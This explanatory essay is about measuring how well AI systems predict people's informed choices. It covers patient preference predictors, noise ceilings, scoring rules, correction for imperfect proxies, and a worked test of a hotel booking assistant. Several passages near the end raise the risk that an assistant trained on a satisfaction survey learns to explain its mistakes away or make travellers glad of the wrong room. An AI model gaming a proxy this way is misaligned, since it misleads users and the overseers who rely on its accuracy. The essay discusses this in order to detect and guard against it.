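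*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposes predicting a patient's treatment preferences with a language model that learns from the patient's own words. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that writing like someone is a different task from predicting their medical choices. The model should do well if the person's messages discuss treatment or risk, but many people's messages don't.

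Tests of language models have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4, now an old model, 28 choices by each of 50 computer-generated cancer patients, and it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. With only five examples, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 correctly predicted 80% of choices between kidney transplants after seeing five earlier choices by the same computer-generated patient. A statistical model had generated those patients from real responses, so the test measures how well GPT-4 predicts that model, which may be easier than predicting people.

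*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested language models on real people's decisions about which patients should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions of the rest. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy, so the examples did contain useful information about the person.

A predictor's score can depend as much on when researchers ask people for their answers as on which model they test. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people described their values to an agent running on GPT-4o. In each of five imaginary situations, they decided whether they would want CPR, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons. They said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases they had just chosen the opposite, so the agent had matched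 only 56 of their 75 original answers, or 75%. Predicting the most common answer for each situation would have matched 53, although nobody could have known those answers in advance.

In those nine cases, people may have learned something from the agent's reasons, or they may have been swayed by a fluent argument about a hard question. A tester who records only that people later agreed can't tell which happened, and counts all nine as successes.

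Testing a predictor on real emergencies is even harder. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a University of Washington researcher's plan to test AI surrogates on hospital data. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms that it was right. That leaves out everyone who died, and survivors may confirm a prediction partly because they are glad to be alive.

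### How long the answers last

Nearly all of these studies use a person's answer to a hypothetical question as the ground truth. Shalowitz and colleagues explain that there is no way to find out what incapacitated patients want at the time. But someone who imagines a coma while healthy may answer differently after a month in hospital.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with suitable data. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is less reassuring. In ten of its 25 studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point. More patients changed when researchers asked more often.

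Some of the early answers were probably uninformed. In three of the studies, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. A predictor that correctly predicted what these patients would want once they understood their illness would have lost points whenever its prediction differed from their first answer.

### Quick answers and slow ones

Considered answers are slow to collect, so researchers have tried to predict them from quick ones. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested whether a computer could learn what people would conclude after some thought, using many quick judgements and fewer slow ones. The quick judgements are a little like Dana's request, and the slow ones a little like her informed choice.

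Volunteers gave probabilities in answer to estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. In another task, volunteers judged whether politicians' statements were true, with longer time limits and a search engine. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

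The researchers scored each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the person's slow answer, so lower scores were better. On the estimation questions, always predicting that people would say 50% scored 0.138, and the best method scored 0.098. When they hid the slow answers for 97% of the training cases, the best score was 0.112. Quick answers can therefore replace many slow ones, at least on questions like these.

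Evans and colleagues also tried a predictor that knew the correct answer to every question and assumed people would reach it with complete confidence. It scored 0.216, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often still unsure or wrong after four minutes. For the same reason, an assistant that knew which room was best for Dana might poorly predict what she would want.

The researchers concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. Slow answers differed less from quick ones than they had hoped, so there was little change to predict. Half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer, which made real differences between people hard to distinguish from noise. The best method on the estimation questions ignored who was answering. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the methods of the time to learn much from the wording.

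Today's language models would interpret the questions far better, but the other two problems would remain. Evans and colleagues recommended using tasks that need more research and thought, collecting more answers from each person, and asking about more than objective facts. To follow this advice, someone testing booking assistants could choose facts that change a fair number of minds and ask each traveller about several trips.

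### The best score anyone could get

Even a perfect predictor will get some answers wrong if people answer the same question inconsistently. The noise ceiling is the highest score any predictor could reach given this inconsistency, and a tester can estimate it by asking people the same question twice.

Suppose every traveller has a stable preference between two rooms but sometimes gives the wrong answer, perhaps by misreading a price. Let a be the chance that an answer matches the stable preference, and suppose that errors in the two answers are independent. The answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

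chance of repeating an answer = a² + (1 − a)²

If a is 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. So if people repeat their answer 82% of the time, a predictor that always knew their stable preference would score 90%. In general,

a = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

where r is the share of people who repeat their answer. The predictor can score higher than 82% because it makes no errors of its own. When someone's two answers differ, it still matches one of them.

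This calculation assumes that everyone is equally error-prone. Suppose instead that 64% of travellers always give the same answer and the other 36% have no preference and toss a coin. Half of the coin-tossers will repeat their answer by chance, so 64% + 18% = 82% of travellers repeat themselves, as before. But nobody can predict more than half of the coin tosses, so the best possible score is now 82%. If a tester knows only that 82% of people repeat themselves, the ceiling could be anywhere from 82% to 90%.

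Asking people twice can also misjudge the ceiling. The estimate will be too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, as some may, and too low if they really change their minds in between.

In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues asked 104 patients whether they preferred life-prolonging care or comfort care. A month later, 81% gave the same answer. If all the differences were random errors, the ceiling from the formula would be about 89%. But some of these patients had probably changed their minds, since they were very ill and had just discussed new scan results.

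Random errors can also look like changes of mind. If answers match a stable preference 90% of the time, the chance of giving the same answer seven times in a row is 0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷, or about 48%, so a study that asked seven times would record a change for about 52% of patients even if nobody had changed their mind. This may partly explain why Murali and colleagues found more instability in studies that asked more often.

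### Predicting that nobody will change their mind

The obvious baseline is to predict that the facts will make no difference. In the earlier example with 1,000 informed travellers, this baseline scored 68% and the assistant scored 78%. If the noise ceiling is 90%, the assistant gained 10 of the 22 points available above the baseline, or 45%. If the ceiling is 82%, it gained 10 of 14, or 71%.

The overall score still doesn't show how well the assistant predicts changes of mind. Its 1,000 predictions break down like this:

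| | Changed rooms | Kept the room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant predicted a change | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Assistant predicted no change | 170 | 630 | 800 |
| **Total** | **320** | **680** | **1,000** |

The assistant predicted 150 of the 320 changes, or 47%, and the baseline predicted none. These cases need a separate score because predicting informed preferences is useful when a fact would change someone's choice. Otherwise, the assistant can simply follow the request.

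When few people would change their minds, the less useful assistant can have the higher overall accuracy. Suppose that 3 in 100 travellers would switch hotels if they knew the lift was slow. One assistant never predicts a change and scores 97%. Another correctly predicts all three changes but also wrongly predicts five others, so it scores 95%. Most people would surely prefer the second assistant, because it asks five travellers an unnecessary question about lifts but saves three from a hotel they wouldn't have wanted.

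An assistant could foresee every change by predicting one for everybody. So besides looking at the people who changed, a tester should report the share of predicted changes that happened, which is 75% here.

### Scoring probabilities

A prediction that "she would switch" could mean a 51% chance or a 99% chance. The difference matters when the assistant decides whether to mention the builders, so the tester should ask for a probability and score that.

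This calls for a proper scoring rule, like the one for the bets on soundproofed rooms, so that the assistant can't gain by misstating what it expects. The squared error that Evans and colleagues used is an example. Suppose the assistant states a probability p that a traveller will switch. Its error is (1 − p)² if the traveller switches and p² otherwise. If the real chance is q, the average error is

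q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The assistant can affect only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. If the real chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average squared error of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. With absolute errors instead, stating 70% would give 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so the assistant would score better by exaggerating its confidence.

The term q(1 − q) is the error that no predictor can avoid. A traveller who answers twice, independently, gives two different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), so the unavoidable error is half the share of people whose answers differ. If 82% repeat their answer and 18% don't, the lowest possible error is 0.09. This is true whether everyone makes occasional errors or a minority answer at random, so the limit is easier to determine than the noise ceiling for accuracy.

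The baselines need probabilities too. In the hotel example, predicting a 0% chance of a change for everyone gives an error of 0.32. Predicting 32% for everyone gives about 0.22, so an assistant needs an error below 0.22 to show that it can tell travellers apart.

In the kidney study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4's average stated confidence was close to its accuracy (75.6% and 75.5% with one example choice). This is a good sign, but a model that gave 75.6% confidence every time would match its accuracy equally well. The squared error would show whether GPT-4 was more confident in the cases it got right.

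### Correcting for a faulty proxy

A tester often has no informed choices to compare predictions with and has to use a proxy, such as whether travellers say they are glad of the room. If the tester knows how often the proxy is wrong, they can correct for its errors.

Let θ be the share of the assistant's predictions that are right. Suppose the proxy confirms a share s of the right predictions and rejects a share c of the wrong ones. The predictions it confirms include right ones and also wrong ones that it failed to reject, so

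observed score = s × θ + (1 − c) × (1 − θ)

Solving this for θ gives

θ = (observed score + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Statisticians call s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' work, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

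Suppose 80% of travellers say they are glad. If the survey confirms 90% of right predictions but rejects only 25% of wrong ones, the assistant's true accuracy is

(0.80 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.15, or about 33%

If the survey rejects 60% of wrong predictions, the true accuracy is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. Two assistants could therefore have the same satisfaction rate even though one is right more than twice as often, if the less accurate one is better at making people feel good about the wrong room.

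The corrected estimate is imprecise when a proxy barely separates right predictions from wrong ones. With the weaker survey, the observed score would be 75% if every prediction were wrong and 90% if every prediction were right. Because the full range of accuracy covers only 15 points of observed score, an error of one point in that score shifts the estimate by almost seven points. With 1,000 replies, the observed 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the estimated accuracy could range from about 17% to 50%.

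Errors in s and c matter just as much. If the survey actually rejects 30% of wrong predictions instead of 25%, the estimate rises from 33% to 50%. If it rejects 20%, the estimate falls to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that when language models grade other models, the estimate becomes unstable if s + c − 1 is small.

Sometimes no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked conversations between customers and a transaction agent and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it reported no failures, which could mean that there were none or that there were many of a kind the model never detects. The paper concludes that only independent data from people can put a limit on the true rate.

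### Finding the error rates

Correcting for a proxy's errors requires some cases where the right answer is known, so that the tester can learn how often the proxy is wrong. With the correction, a few hundred informed choices may be enough to support conclusions about many thousands of bookings.

This is fairly simple for simulated travellers. The tester informs a random group of real travellers, records what they book, and checks how often their simulated versions would have graded the assistant's predictions correctly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method that avoids dividing by a small number:

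estimate = accuracy in the informed group + λ × (proxy's score for everyone else − proxy's score for the informed group)

For example, suppose the assistant was right about 78% of the informed travellers, while scoring it against the simulated travellers gives an accuracy of 84% for that group and 82% for everyone else. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 78 + 0.5 × (82 − 84) = 77%. The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the proxy is useless, λ will be close to zero, and the estimate will be close to the 78% from the informed group.

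The error rates of a survey taken after the stay are harder to measure. Travellers whose informed choices are known have, by definition, heard about the builders. If they end up in the noisy room, they know what they missed and will probably be less glad than travellers who never heard of the alternative. Error rates measured on informed travellers may therefore be wrong for uninformed ones.

Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on one group also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured the model's error rates on pairs involving AI reviewers and applied the same rates to pairs of human reviewers, an assumption they call plausible but untested.

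The error rates also depend on the assistant. Survey respondents might reject most of an honest assistant's mistakes but very few of those made by an assistant that has learned to explain its mistakes away. The tester should measure the error rates again for each assistant, especially one trained on the survey.

### Using several proxies

Combining proxies helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two proxies each confirm 90% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones, and that half of the assistant's predictions are right. After one confirmation, the chance that a prediction is right rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. If the proxies' errors are independent, a second confirmation raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.16), or 84%.

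If the second proxy always agrees with the first, the chance stays at 69%. A tester who assumed the two were independent would report 84%, and would become more confident with each added proxy of the same kind, even though it provided no new information.

Hindsight endorsement and felt regret probably share many errors, because a traveller who never learns about the other room will endorse her choice and feel no regret. A simulated traveller may share the assistant's blind spots. It might be better to combine a survey after the stay with an estimate from travellers who already knew about the noise. The estimate may be wrong if those travellers differ from Dana, but this error doesn't depend on whether anybody hid the quieter room from her.

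The tester can check whether two proxies make errors independently by using predictions known to be wrong. If each proxy confirms 40% of these predictions, independent proxies will both confirm about 16% of them. If both confirm the same 35%, they are mostly making the same mistakes. The tester should then count how often each combination of answers goes with a right prediction, instead of multiplying the separate rates.

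### A test for the hotel booking

A tester could put all of this together in a test of 12,000 travellers like Dana who have asked for the $90 room and agreed to a study that may leave out some details about the hotels.

1. The tester writes down which facts count, how travellers learn them, how long they can reflect and what counts as their answer.
2. The assistant states the probability that each traveller would book the $130 room after reading about the builders. The tester stores these frozen predictions.
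3. The tester draws 1,000 travellers at random to read one of three plain sentences about the builders, and another 1,000 as a control group to see only the ordinary listings. Both groups then book with their own money.
4. For the other 10,000, the assistant books whichever room it thinks they would want if informed, without mentioning the builders.
5. The tester asks the informed travellers how noisy they expect the cheaper hotel to be and what each room costs. The scores include everyone, but these answers show whether the sentences worked.
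6. The next day, before the bookings become final, 300 of the informed travellers see the same information in a new order and choose again.
7. After the trip, the tester asks the 10,000 whether they are glad of their room, using a question that the assistant's developer had no part in writing.

Suppose the informed travellers book as in the earlier table, 82% of those who choose twice repeat their choice, and the assistant's squared error is 0.16. The tester could report these results:

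| | Assistant | Always predict no change | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that match informed choices | 78% | 68% | 82% to 90% |
| Changes of room that it foresaw | 47% | 0% | |
| Predicted changes that happened | 75% | None predicted | |
| Average squared error | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The tester should also compare travellers' choices after each of the three sentences. If 31% to 33% choose the $130 room after each one, the wording probably makes little difference. If 20% choose it after one sentence and 45% after another, at least a quarter of the travellers would answer differently depending on what they read. Their entry should be "no settled preference", although the test doesn't identify them.

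The tester can work out the survey's error rates without telling the other 10,000 travellers about the builders. Suppose the tester divides everyone into two equal groups, according to how confident the assistant was. In the informed sample, 90% of the confident predictions and 66% of the unsure ones were right. Because the sample was drawn at random, the same percentages should apply to the 10,000. If 88.5% of travellers with a confident prediction say they are glad, compared with 84.9% of those with an unsure one, then a 24-point difference in accuracy has raised the share who say they are glad by only 3.6 points.

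Extending that line in both directions gives 90% glad if every prediction were right and 75% if every prediction were wrong. These rates match the weaker survey above, which rejects only 25% of wrong predictions. The method assumes that the survey works equally well for both groups. That assumption could fail if the assistant is unsure mainly about easy-going people who would be glad of any room. The method also needs a lot of data. Even with 5,000 replies from each group, the difference of 3.6 points has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

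With these error rates, the company can use the survey to track the assistant's accuracy between full tests. Suppose 87% of travellers are glad six months later. The corrected accuracy is (0.87 − 0.75) / 0.15, or 80%, which looks like a small improvement on 78%. But if the developer has trained the assistant on the survey since the last full test, it may have learned to make people glad of the wrong room. If 85% of travellers with a wrong prediction now say they are glad, instead of 75%, the same 87% means the accuracy has fallen to 40%. The company should therefore inform another 1,000 travellers each time it retrains the assistant, and keep their answers out of the training data.
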